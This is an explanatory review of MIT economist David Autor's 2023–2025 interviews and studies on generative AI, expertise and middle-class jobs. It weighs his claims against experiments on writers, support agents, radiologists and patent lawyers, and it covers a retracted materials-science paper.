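# David Autor's podcast and press interviews on generative AI and work, 2023–2025

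## Who is David Autor, and what was he arguing about AI?

David Autor is a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how technology and foreign trade change people's work and earnings. He became known for finding that computers had eroded the office and factory jobs that once supported Americans without college degrees, and that Chinese imports had done lasting damage to many manufacturing towns. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he began making a more hopeful argument to journalists and podcast hosts. He said AI could bring more people into skilled, decently paid work, including people who never finished college, though he did not say that it would. He made the argument most fully in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*.

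Autor co-directs MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative and the labor studies program at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists. The *Economist* called him "the academic voice of the American worker" in 2019, and later that year the comedian John Oliver called him a "twerpy MIT economist". In Social Science Space's *David Autor on the Labor Market* (2025), he said that labor economists care less about averages than about who does well and who does badly. Much of his research is about the 60 percent of American workers who have no four-year degree.

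### What computers did to the middle

Before AI, a computer could do only what a programmer had spelled out step by step. Computers could still take over a great deal of work, because much of it consisted of following steps. In WBUR's *How artificial intelligence can help American workers* (2024), an episode of the radio show *On Point*, Autor gave the examples of accounting, proofreading, typesetting and the fixed routines of the assembly line. The falling cost of computing mattered just as much, because clerks' wages could not fall as far. In an August 2023 talk, which OpenAI posted as *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future* (2025), Autor said the cost of carrying out a standardized instruction fell a trillion-fold or more between 1950 and about 2010.

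The workers exposed to computerization had what Autor calls mass expertise, which is the skill of following set procedures accurately. Someone with a high school education could acquire it. These workers included typists, bookkeepers, telephone operators and machinists. They needed to read, do arithmetic and handle expensive equipment without mistakes, but their employers did not want much independent judgment from them. Written procedures made their jobs possible to learn, but also easy to program. These were middle-skill jobs, which take real training but no four-year degree, and for much of the twentieth century they paid a middle-class wage.

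Professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers had the opposite experience. They have elite expertise, meaning the judgment to handle individual cases that the rules don't cover, and easier access to information made that judgment more productive. In economists' terms, the computer complemented the lawyer because it made her skills more valuable, and substituted for the typist because it did the same work. Waiters, cleaners and security guards were affected indirectly. No machine could do their jobs, but people who would once have gone into offices and factories now competed for those jobs, and Autor argues that this pushed down their already low pay.

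Economists call it job polarization when high-paid and low-paid work grow while jobs in the middle shrink. Autor showed his OpenAI audience a barbell-shaped chart of growth in ten broad groups of occupations, ranked by pay. He said in that talk that polarization accounts for only part of the rise in earnings inequality since 1980, and he gave unions and public high schools some of the credit for the middle class that came before. He told *On Point* that computers had not lowered wages on average, but had raised some people's pay a lot while other people's fell.

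He has also tried to measure the work that technology creates. The Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their forms and adds unfamiliar ones that appear often enough. With Anna Salomons, Caroline Chin and Bryan Seegmiller, Autor used more than eight decades of these additions to trace when new kinds of work appeared. Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of *On Point*, told him the results showed that 60 percent of the jobs of 2018 had not existed in 1940, but that since 1980 technology had replaced more jobs than it generated. He agreed but objected to the conclusion listeners might draw.

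### Expertise instead of a job count

Autor thinks the number of jobs is the wrong thing to worry about in rich countries. He expects them to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates are low, the retired population is growing, and everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 has already been born. In Pitchfork Economics' podcast episode *How AI Could Help Rebuild the Middle Class with David Autor*, he called this scarcity artificial, since plenty of people elsewhere would come if rich countries let them in. In a *Financial Times* interview excerpted in Dawson's *David Autor on the design of how we use AI and work polarization*, he said he does worry about the number of jobs in Mumbai.

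Autor's demographic argument covers only the supply of workers. For demand, he relies on history. Farming employed about 35 percent of Americans in 1900 and about 1 percent in 2022, and other work took its place. This is a good precedent, but it doesn't guarantee the same outcome again. Autor himself writes that no economic law makes new work appear as fast as automation displaces old work, and that automation has lately been faster.

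Autor would rather discuss whether the jobs that remain call for expertise. In the OpenAI talk, he defined expertise as the knowledge or competency in a particular domain that a person needs to accomplish some goal. It commands good pay only if the goal has market value, which card tricks, for example, do not, and if the expertise is scarce, since nobody earns a premium for expertise that everyone has.

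His standard illustration compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both save lives by making quick decisions that stop vehicles from hitting people or each other. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. The essay correctly gives the ratio as "nearly four times", but in interviews Autor raises it to "more than four" and then to five. He says social value can't explain the gap, because a town would pay $130,000 if it had to in order to keep children from being run over on the way to school. But almost any adult can start as a crossing guard without training, while a controller needs years of study and apprenticeship, so a controller could fill in for a crossing guard but not the reverse.

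By 2025 he was using the same pair to argue against ranking occupations by their "exposure" to AI and treating exposure as danger, a common practice in the AI debate. Air traffic controllers are as exposed to technology as anyone, but they depend on it. Without radar, GPS and two-way radios, he told Chakrabarti, a controller would be a person standing in a field staring at the sky. London taxi drivers were exposed too, and smartphone navigation made the knowledge of the city's streets they had spent almost three years memorizing nearly worthless. Autor argues that the danger depends on whether the technology takes over a job's expert tasks or the chores around them.

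Autor avoids the word "skill" because it sounds one-dimensional to him, as if people with more schooling just had more of it. Someone can have expertise in coding an app or in remodeling a kitchen.

Nick Hanauer, the investor who co-hosts *Pitchfork Economics*, pressed Autor on whether scarcity sets pay. Hanauer said some McDonald's workers earn $20 an hour and others $7.25 for the same job, and he attributed the difference to power. Autor partly agreed. He said occupations rank in much the same order by pay in almost every country, but the gaps between them vary enormously depending on how a society organizes itself. That distinction seems fair, and it limits what the crossing guard example can prove. Scarce expertise explains why the controller earns more, but not why she earns four times as much rather than twice.

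### Why AI might be different

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People ride bicycles, tell jokes and recognize a friend's face in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers couldn't automate such tasks because they couldn't write out the steps. Economists call this problem Polanyi's paradox. In a paper from the mid-2010s, Autor used it to explain why computers had not taken over work at either end of the labor market, since the surgeon's judgment and the cleaner's dexterity both relied on tacit knowledge.

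Machine learning removes the need to write rules down, because the system learns from examples. No one has a formal recipe for persuasive marketing copy, but a language model picks up patterns from an enormous amount of existing text and produces something similar. Autor told Greg Rosalsky of NPR's *Planet Money*, in an article that Michigan Public carries as *What if AI could rebuild the middle class?*, that he now spoke of "Polanyi's revenge", by which he meant that computers have tacit knowledge that they cannot explain to us. He usually compares older software to a musician who plays the notes on the page, and AI to one who improvises.

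In 2024 Autor often said that AI was bad at what computers had always been good at, such as arithmetic and keeping facts straight. This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of the time, but current models are very strong at mathematics, so his contrast between AI and traditional computing now has to rest on how the systems learn.

Autor argues that computers made rule-following cheap, which lowered the value of people who followed rules and raised the value of people who exercised judgment. His whole argument depends on the next step, that AI can support judgment. If it does so for workers below the top of a profession, they could take on some of the decisions now reserved for elite experts, reversing the effect of the last forty years. Autor said on *On Point* that it would be somewhat surprising if such a different technology had the same effects as the old one.

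Perhaps so, but a different effect isn't necessarily a better one. A machine with tacit knowledge might help a nurse do part of a doctor's work, or it might do that part without the nurse. Autor told Rosalsky that he would not rule out a future in which a few "super experts" oversaw machines that did everything else. He thought it unlikely, at least across the whole economy and anytime soon, because people still had the advantage in physical work, common sense and dealing with other people.

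### The thesis and its status

*Noema* published the essay on 12 February 2024. The same month, NBER issued a version with academic references, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024), in which Autor acknowledges financial support from Google, among others. He argues that AI, used well, can enable more workers to make some of the high-stakes decisions now made by doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. These workers would need enough foundational training in the field to judge whether the tool's output is right. If this works, Autor expects middle-skill jobs to come back and services that depend on scarce experts to get cheaper. He cites an estimate by two Federal Reserve economists that, relative to household incomes, health care prices rose by around 200 percent and education prices by around 600 percent over four decades.

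Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." In the NBER abstract, he describes it as "an argument about what is possible", and he told Hanauer it was possible but not certain, because institutions and incentives determine how people use a technology. For example, North Korea has nuclear weapons but no civilian nuclear power plants, while Japan has dozens of plants but no weapons.

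Autor says outright in the essay that jobs will stay plentiful, calling this "a demographic fact". His disclaimer covers only the claim about the middle class, which is conditional. Retellings tend to drop the condition. The NOMIS Foundation, for example, published a translated excerpt from his interview with the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* as *Artificial intelligence will reduce inequality* (2023). The condition also makes the thesis hard to refute, because if things go wrong, Autor can fairly answer that people used AI badly. But he is still committed to two claims that evidence can support or weaken: that AI can lift moderately trained workers toward expert performance, and that their expertise will stay scarce enough to earn a good wage.

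Autor had made most of this argument before February 2024. Nine months earlier, heLtold Rosalsky, "Let's use AI to reinstate the middle class," and gave the same history of artisans and factories and the same call for foundational skills. At the time, he had two new studies to cite, both of which found that AI helped weaker workers most.

### The interviews in order

- May 2023: NPR's *Planet Money*. Rosalsky's written article came out on 9 May, and a 21-minute episode, Planet Money's *How AI could help rebuild the middle class* (2023), on 17 May. A Korean blogger, 한국의 메타몽 (2023), in *How AI could help the middle class*, reposted a transcript of the episode.
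- Undated: the *Financial Times* interview with Delphine Strauss. MIT News lists it with the date left blank, and Dawson's long excerpts carry no date either.
- 1 April 2024: a *New York Times* profile, to which Jayakumar (2024) links under its headline, *How One Tech Skeptic Decided A.I. Might Benefit the Middle Class*.
- 20 May 2024: WBUR's *On Point*, rebroadcast on 30 December. Full transcript.
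- 31 December 2024: *Pitchfork Economics*, recorded about a month after the US election. Full transcript.
- April 2025: the *Financial Times* podcast *The Economics Show*, with Martin Wolf. MIT News quotes Autor as expecting no "economic implosion of work" anytime soon.
- 2 June 2025: *Social Science Bites*, with David Edmonds. Full transcript.
- 2 July 2025: Possible's *David Autor on AI's impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets* (2025), 63 minutes with Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. The show posts transcripts on its own site.
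- 4 July 2025: *VoxTalks Economics*, a live recording at a policy forum in the series, which the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative lists as *Automation and the value of expertise* (2025).

The OpenAI talk also has a full transcript, and so does a later podcast, Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), he says again that the danger is the devaluation of expertise, and that the country is running out of workers.

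## How did he say AI could let more people do expert work, and has the evidence held up?

Autor's claim has held up in part. Experiments have found that less experienced people do better work while using AI, and his warning that users need enough training to check the output still looks right. In an experiment he published in 2026 on whether using AI also makes people better at their jobs, junior lawyers showed no average gain.

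### Guidance and guardrails

Autor starts from the claim that the most valuable work in the economy is making decisions. His examples on WBUR were treating a cancer patient, landing a plane and rewiring a house. All of these require judgment, and mistakes have serious consequences.

Autor describes AI as support for the person making a decision. It can provide what he calls guidance, by suggesting something the person hadn't considered, and guardrails, by warning them against a dangerous step such as prescribing two drugs that interact badly. This could let someone who knows the field but isn't at the top of it take on harder cases. They would still make the decisions and need to know enough to reject bad advice, which is why Autor insists on foundational training. In *How AI will Change Your Job with MIT Economics Professor David Autor*, an interview for MIT's computer science laboratory,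 CSAIL, he said AI is "not like a calculator where you just punch in the numbers".

Nurse practitioners are Autor's usual example. They are registered nurses with a master's degree and further training who diagnose, prescribe and treat, which only physicians used to do. Autor told WBUR that the occupation was created by nurses who felt underused and fought for it over the objections of the American Medical Association, not by technology. Nurse practitioners now rely heavily on electronic records, diagnostic software and programs that check prescriptions, and he can easily imagine better tools expanding what they do.

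The nurse practitioner example shows that a well-paid job can exist just below the doctor's, but it supports the rest of Autor's argument less well. If nurses needed a political campaign to get the work, better tools may change little where licensing rules stay the same. Nurse practitioners also have more schooling than most Americans, so theirs isn't a middle-skill job. Autor's other suggestions are closer to middle-skill work, such as building contractors who could handle more of the engineering in a remodeled house, or programmers with a two-year degree. He offered no evidence about them on the show.

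On Pitchfork Economics, Autor imagined replacing the fuse box in his hundred-year-old house with a breaker box. YouTube has hundreds of videos on how to do it. Someone who has never used a wire stripper would follow one and get electrocuted or set the house on fire, while a master electrician doesn't need the video. It helps someone in between, who has done a few electrical projects and has a meter to test the circuit. Autor said he was in that position with software. He can use AI to write code in a programming language he doesn't know, because he knows enough to tell when the output is right. He called AI dangerous for people who can't tell.

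If the fuse box example applies generally, AI should help people with some training the most and complete beginners hardly at all, but the early experiments seemed to show something different.

### Writers and support agents

One of the two studies available to Autor in May 2023 was an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then graduate students at MIT. They paid 453 college-educated professionals to write things like press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Everyone did one task unaided, then a random half got access to ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40 percent and raised their grades by 18 percent. Those who had done badly on the first task narrowed the gap with the others considerably.

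For the other study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had data on 5,179 customer support agents for a software company that was introducing an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. The gain was 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. Agents with two months on the job did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it.

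Weak workers can produce better output without gaining expertise, though. In an early version of their paper, Noy and Zhang reported that 68 percent of the people with ChatGPT had handed in its first output unedited, and they concluded that it mostly substituted for effort instead of complementing skill. If so, the weaker writers may have caught up largely because they and the stronger writers were both submitting ChatGPT's prose. An employer who can get the same text directly from ChatGPT has little reason to pay the weaker writers more for it.

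The call center study, *Generative AI at work*, has better evidence of learning. During outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. More results like that would strengthen Autor's argument, although customer support is quick to learn and rarely involves high-stakes decisions. The study also doesn't show what happened to wages.

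Neither study really contradicts the fuse box example, because the workers in both were closer to the man with the meter than to the man who has never held a wire stripper. Noy and Zhang's participants were professionals who already wrote as part of their jobs, and even a new support agent has had some training.

### Radiologists

Autor also described on WBUR a case in which AI hadn't helped. His MIT colleagues Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, with Alex Moehring and Pranav Rajpurkar, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI tool's predictions, and with and without the patient's background information. Autor said that the tool alone was about as accurate as 60 percent of radiologists, but that radiologists did worse with it than on their own. He said this happened because doctors and the software tend to be unsure about the same scans. When both were unsure, the doctors deferred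 to the software, even though they knew more about the patient. When both were confident and disagreed, the doctors overruled it, when in his view they should at least have asked why.

Autor's account is harsher than the paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Agarwal and his co-authors found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because better readings of some scans offset worse readings of others. Autor's other figure is about right, since they found the tool more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists they studied. His explanation is also close to theirs. They found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent opinions even though both came largely from the same image.

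Autor took the result to mean that using AI requires judgment. But the radiologists had plenty of judgment about X-rays and lacked a sense of when to trust this particular machine, which medical training alone doesn't supply. Agarwal and his co-authors also reach a conclusion that Autor left out of the broadcast. They argue that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each scan either to a doctor or to the AI, and only rarely to a doctor assisted by AI. This is a problem for the idea of guidance and guardrails, in which the human and the machine work on the same case.

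He returned to radiology in a podcast interview with Lynn Thoman, *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*. He said radiologists were busier than ever because reading scans is only part of their job. He expected AI to remain a better collaborator than a replacement for quite a while, but did not rule out that it could eventually do the job alone.

### The materials-science paper

For a few months, a paper on industrial research seemed to offer striking support for Autor's view that AI rewards judgment. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and came up with 17 percent more product innovations. He also claimed that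 the top scientists gained far more than the weakest because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* he was "floored" by the paper, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* (2025). His MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

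Autor discussed a materials-science study in the interview for MIT's computer science laboratory. It was almost certainly this one, since he had publicly championed the paper and no similar study was getting comparable attention. Another podcast, Me, Myself, and AI, rebroadcast the interview on 4 March 2025 as *How AI Will Change Your Job*. TechCrunch reports that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had already raised concerns about the paper in January with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. Autor may well have recorded the interview before he heard those concerns, since the March episode was a repeat.

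On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper in a statement titled *Assuring an accurate research record*. After a confidential review, it had asked the preprint site to withdraw the paper and had contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. MIT cited student privacy law and did not explain what was wrong with the paper, but it said Toner-Rodgers had left the university. Acemoglu and Autor said in a joint statement that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Autor told *The Wall Street Journal* that the affair was "heartbreaking", and its later article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, quotes him as saying, "There is no world where this makes any sense".

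The paper is no longer usable as evidence. Autor's case is weaker without it, because it had seemed to show that expertise helped people get more out of AI, while the writing and call center studies had mostly shown AI improving the performance of the weakest workers.

### The patent lawyers

Most experiments on AI at work had tested people only while they had AI help. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, also tested people without it. Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, reports that the researchers approached 24 intellectual property law firms that regularly work for Google, and 11 took part. Within each firm, they randomly gave about two-thirds of the lawyers an AI writing assistant for three months, so 90 lawyers had the tool and 43 did not. About a third of each group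 dropped out, leaving 91 who finished every task.

The assistant was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite passages on request, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of different readers and look for inconsistencies. After 10 days, each lawyer received notes and drawings for an invention and the main claim, the sentence that defines what the patent protects. They had two hours to write five to seven more claims and a detailed description. After 90 days, they did a harder task of the same kind. Patent attorneys at an outside firm, who didn't know which lawyers had used AI, graded the drafts on qualities such as legal enforceability, technical accuracy and clarity.

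The lawyers with AI wrote better drafts than the control group, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The smaller difference equals about ten percentile points, according to a Korean summary of the study, 박정환 (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Most of the improvement came from fewer weak drafts rather than more excellent ones. The AI users also finished the first task about 10 minutes sooner than the control group, who took around 110 minutes.

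At 90 days, everyone also had to correct an error-filled, AI-generated patent draft without using AI. This task, which lawyers call redlining, resembles the checking that senior lawyers normally do. For example, a good reviewer strikes out words such as "must" and "essential" because they can needlessly narrow what the patent covers. Senior lawyers (those with at least seven years' experience) who had spent the three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but more of them did well and more did badly, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

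Autor told *Fortune* that AI had turned out to be "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*). He said that only people who already had "foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills, and he warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study, paid the direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, while Autor holds a visiting fellowship there. MIT's human-subjects committee decided that MIT was not engaged in the research, though Google described the paper as Autor's independent work. The trial's public registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lists Google's "product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the control group. Google therefore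 had an interest in good results for its tool. The blind grading and advance registration give some protection against that, and the finding about juniors does little to promote the tool.

The size of the sample worries me more than the funding would worry most readers of the paper.

The registration allowed for up to 350 lawyers, but only 24 juniors completed the redlining task, seven of them in the control group. So the standard error of the comparison among juniors is, by a rough calculation, about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the seniors' entire gain. The experiment might easily have missed an equal gain among juniors. The registration also included redlining in both rounds, but the lawyers did it only in the second, so there is no first-round score for comparison.

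The description of AI as a "performance equalizer" is also shaky. The juniors' drafts seemed to improve more than the seniors', but Dolan notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' own summary, Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, makes the safer claim that AI raised the quality of work "across the board".

### What is left of the 2024 claim

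The claim that AI improves people's output has held up. Writers, support agents and patent lawyers all did better work with it, and the lawyers were still benefiting after three months.

Autor's claim that workers need foundational training has also held up, perhaps in a stronger form than he intended. On *Pitchfork Economics* he had said a junior law associate could do more legal work with AI's help. The juniors in his experiment were practicing patent lawyers, with far more education than the office and factory workers whose lost jobs he wants to replace. If even they lacked the mental models they needed to learn from the tool, then foundational training has to include years of practice, which is far more than a few electrical projects and a meter.

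The patent study weakens the hope that beginners will gain expertise by working with AI. Autor never promised this outright. He always said that training had to come first, and he told Thoman that AI could undermine learning, though he called that "a totally separate discussion". But it is hard to separate from the question of who can do expert work. If a tool lets less trained people into a job by making up for what they don't know, and they never learn it, they will depend on the tool and on someone more senior to catch its mistakes. Their employer will then have less reason to pay them as experts.

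This may not happen everywhere, since the support agents seemed to keep some of what they had learned. One possible reason is that a support agent finds out within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the customer's problem, while a patent lawyer may wait years to find out whether a claim stands up in court. That is only a guess, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

All of these experiments studied people doing their own jobs. None of the studies Autor cited tested his larger claim that AI can help people take on work now done by more highly trained professionals, as nurse practitioners came to do some of the work of doctors.

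## Who did he expect to lose, how fast, and what did he want done?

Autor expected workers to lose out wherever a tool makes their rare skill common. If AI lets nurses do more of a doctor's work, for example, nurses and patients gain, but doctors lose some of the scarcity that makes them well paid. He expected some people to lose a specialty and end up in worse-paid work, but he did not expect mass unemployment. He wanted the government to make up part of these workers' lost pay and to steer AI toward uses that keep expertise valuable.

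### When everyone is an expert

Autor raised the problem himself on WBUR, saying there could be "too much of a good thing" because a skill that everybody can exercise isn't worth much. In *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future*, a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Autor (2024) adapted a line from the villain of *The Incredibles* to say that "when everyone is expert, no one is expert."

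His usual example is London taxi drivers, whose memorized map of the city lost its value when smartphone navigation arrived. Londoners call it "the Knowledge", and brain scans show physical changes in people who have learned it. (Autor dated the requirement to learn it to 1865 on WBUR and to 1894 in San Francisco.) Apps such as Waze gave any driver the same routes and current traffic, which nobody could memorize. Cabs still need drivers, but most people can drive, and the apps replaced the knowledge that had kept them out of the job. A friend of a friend of Autor's who drives a London taxi now considers himself an entertainer and tour guide.

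Autor accepted that passengers gain from cheaper rides. He gave no figures for drivers' earnings, so his example shows how expertise can lose its value but not how much these drivers lost.

The example also fits awkwardly with his hopes about nurses, because the navigation app let people with less training do a job that used to require more, which is what he wants medical AI to do. The important difference is that a nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic tool still needs years of study, while a driver with a phone needs little more than a license.

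### Which part of the job the machine takes

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies the economics of computing, turned this difference into a rule about wages and employment. Their main example compares two kinds of clerk who lost routine work to computers. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
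|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 538,000 | 1.48 million |

Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that required specialized knowledge. Fewer people could do that work, so its pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers took over price calculations and record-keeping, which had been the hardest parts of the job. Almost anyone could do the counting and stocking that remained, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

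The rule is that when automation removes the expert part of a job, wages fall and employment rises relative to the economy as a whole, and the reverse happens when it removes the easier part. Routine tasks aren't always the easier ones. Both kinds of clerk lost routine tasks, but those tasks were the expert part of one job and the inexpert part of the other.

In the formal model, every worker has a level of expertise, e, and can do any task that requires e or less. An occupation combines generic tasks that anyone can do with expert tasks, the hardest of which requires φ. Machines can do expert tasks up to a level I, which rises over time, and each worker must be able to do everything else in the job. A worker therefore qualifies if either e or I is at least φ. While I is below φ, machines take over the easier expert tasks, which tends to make qualified workers more productive and better paid.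 Once I reaches φ, machines do all the expert tasks, anyone can enter, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. Automation in this model always raises total output but always leaves someone worse off.

Taken literally, the model is discouraging for middle-skill jobs, because an occupation either keeps its full entry requirement or loses it altogether. Autor's hope for nurses depends on a middle case, in which AI handles enough of a doctor's hardest tasks for a well-trained nurse to take over the rest, but not so many that anyone could. Autor and Thompson note that their framework allows machines to take over tasks in a different order, which the nurse's case would require.

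To test the rule, Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and belongs to a predictable field, such as plumbing or ornithology. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, their later essay for Stanford's *Digitalist Papers*, they report that pay rose by 18 percent when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, and fell in proportion when the requirement fell. So partial losses of expertise occur in practice, even though the model does not allow for them.

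Employment moved the opposite way, as they had predicted. They also found that the number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that lost tasks also losing workers.

The two clerk occupations are less clear evidence than the full set of 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson concede that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done. The number of inventory clerks surely grew partly because online shopping increased the number of warehouses. But higher demand alone would have raised inventory clerks' pay, which instead fell, so the influx of less expert workers remains a good explanation.

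Tim Harford of the *Financial Times*, quoted by MIT News, turned the rule into a question people can ask about their jobs: will AI do the most skilled part, or the low-skill leftovers they have never managed to get rid of? The answer can differ for two people using the same tool in the same office. For a senior software engineer, AI writes the standard code and looks up syntax, which leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing code that works is the expert task, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, though more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills may enter the field.

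They recognize that companies can't all hire engineers who gained their experience somewhere else. They expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to fill the gap if experienced workers are valuable enough. That may be too optimistic, given that the junior patent lawyers in Autor's own experiment showed no average gain in skill after three months with an AI tool.

### The people he named

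On WBUR, Autor said that if AI threatened anyone's work, it most threatened the work of professionals such as doctors, lawyers, software developers and engineers. He also expected some people in software and advertising to find, as taxi drivers had, that there was no longer a market for their expertise.

Autor was "very worried" about people who make images and music. Chakrabarti played him a clip of Mike Cooper, a British voice actor who had followed a link in a marketing email and heard a company's imitation of his voice. Autor called this "intellectual theft". In January 2026 he told Issues in Science and Technology that translators and medical transcriptionists were much more threatened than software developers, and that he also worried about illustrators.

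He had little sympathy for the professionals. He said on WBUR that they had enjoyed "a terrific last five decades" and that their rising pay accounted for much of the growth in inequality. He favored more competition for doctors from nurse practitioners, and for computer scientists with doctorates from people with two-year degrees and good tools. Those competitors would earn more, and their customers would pay less.

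This is a reasonable case for letting doctors' pay grow more slowly, but it treats professionals as a single group. By his and Thompson's reasoning, AI helps the senior engineer, who had the good decades, and hurts the junior engineer. A 24-year-old who has just borrowed money for a degree could bear much of the burden of reducing inequality among professionals without having benefited from those decades.

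### How fast

Autor often cites the Industrial Revolution when asked about the future. It eventually produced a large middle class, and he counts the century from about 1880 to 1980 as a good one for workers with a high school education. But he told Pitchfork Economics that working-class incomes in Britain did not rise for the first 60 years (five decades in the essay with Thompson). Factories ruined skilled artisans and put children and unmarried women into dirty, dangerous work. Autor says that technology has made people richer in the long run, but that could be longer than anyone's career.

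Speed matters because people rarely change to a very different occupation in mid-career, and their children do it instead. Autor told Hanauer that the country could manage if all trucks were going to drive themselves in 20 years, since older drivers would retire and young people would choose other work. He said it would be a crisis if the change were going to happen on New Year's Day.

He generally expected the change to take closer to 20 years. In San Francisco he said that even if AI stopped improving, people would need about two decades to work out what to do with it, as factory owners had needed decades to learn what electric motors were good for. In April 2025 he told Martin Wolf that he expected no implosion of work soon, and added that AI would be "transformative in some activities", according to MIT News.

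By January 2026, he was saying that at least half of workers used AI in their jobs, some without their employers' knowledge, though he didn't name a survey. Using AI at work is very different from being replaced by it, but such quick adoption does weaken the comparison with electric motors. Factories had to be rebuilt around those motors, while an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

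His forecast about jobs has held up well so far. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, November 2026) concludes that AI is changing work without eliminating whole occupations, even though people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Its main example is radiology. Ten years earlier, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in such short supply that some patients wait over a month for a scan or its results.

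Medical transcription may be an exception, since Autor said in January that the occupation had already "disappeared pretty much". His main worry was always about pay and lost specialties. The fact that radiologists have done well can't settle that part of his argument, because an economy can have plenty of jobs while former translators earn much less than they used to.

It is hard even to tell which job losses AI has caused. In December 2024, Autor said AI's effect was "certainly" already visible in slower hiring of software engineers. Thirteen months later he gave a better, more careful answer, pointing out that employment of developers had peaked in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that hiring of young people had slowed in every sector.

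### Why AI would not be another China shock

Economists call the lasting damage that Chinese imports did to American manufacturing areas the China shock, and interviewers ask Autor whether AI will be the next one. In July 2025 he told the *Possible* podcast that it "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock", as Lichtenberg reports. Chinese competition was purely bad news for American companies, he said, because their rivals were suddenly charging much less than they could, but AI would make many companies more productive.

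He gave a fuller and less sweeping answer in the January interview with Issues in Science and Technology, where he said AI might resemble Chinese competition in its speed. Between 2000 and 2007, that competition eliminated more than a million American manufacturing jobs. That isn't a large number for the American economy, but a small set of counties that made things like clothing and cheap furniture lost their main industries. He expected AI's effects to be less concentrated, because it would affect particular occupations and tasks all over the country instead of wiping out whole industries in a few places. Computers had eliminated millions of clerical jobs in the same scattered way, and nobody talks about a "great clerical shock" because the United States never had a clerical capital.

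The point about geography is persuasive. A laid-off translator in a city where most businesses are doing well has better chances than a furniture worker in a town where the other businesses depended on the factory. But clerical workers are a worrying precedent, because Autor's own research counts them among the people computers pushed toward low-paid service work. Their losses were harder to see, and Congress never created a program for them as it did for workers who lost jobs to trade.

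Autor's point about companies is less reassuring for workers. An employer who profits from replacing people has a reason to do it, whereas the furniture maker closed his factory because he had no choice. Autor acknowledged in January that companies that see AI as a gain may still lay people off.

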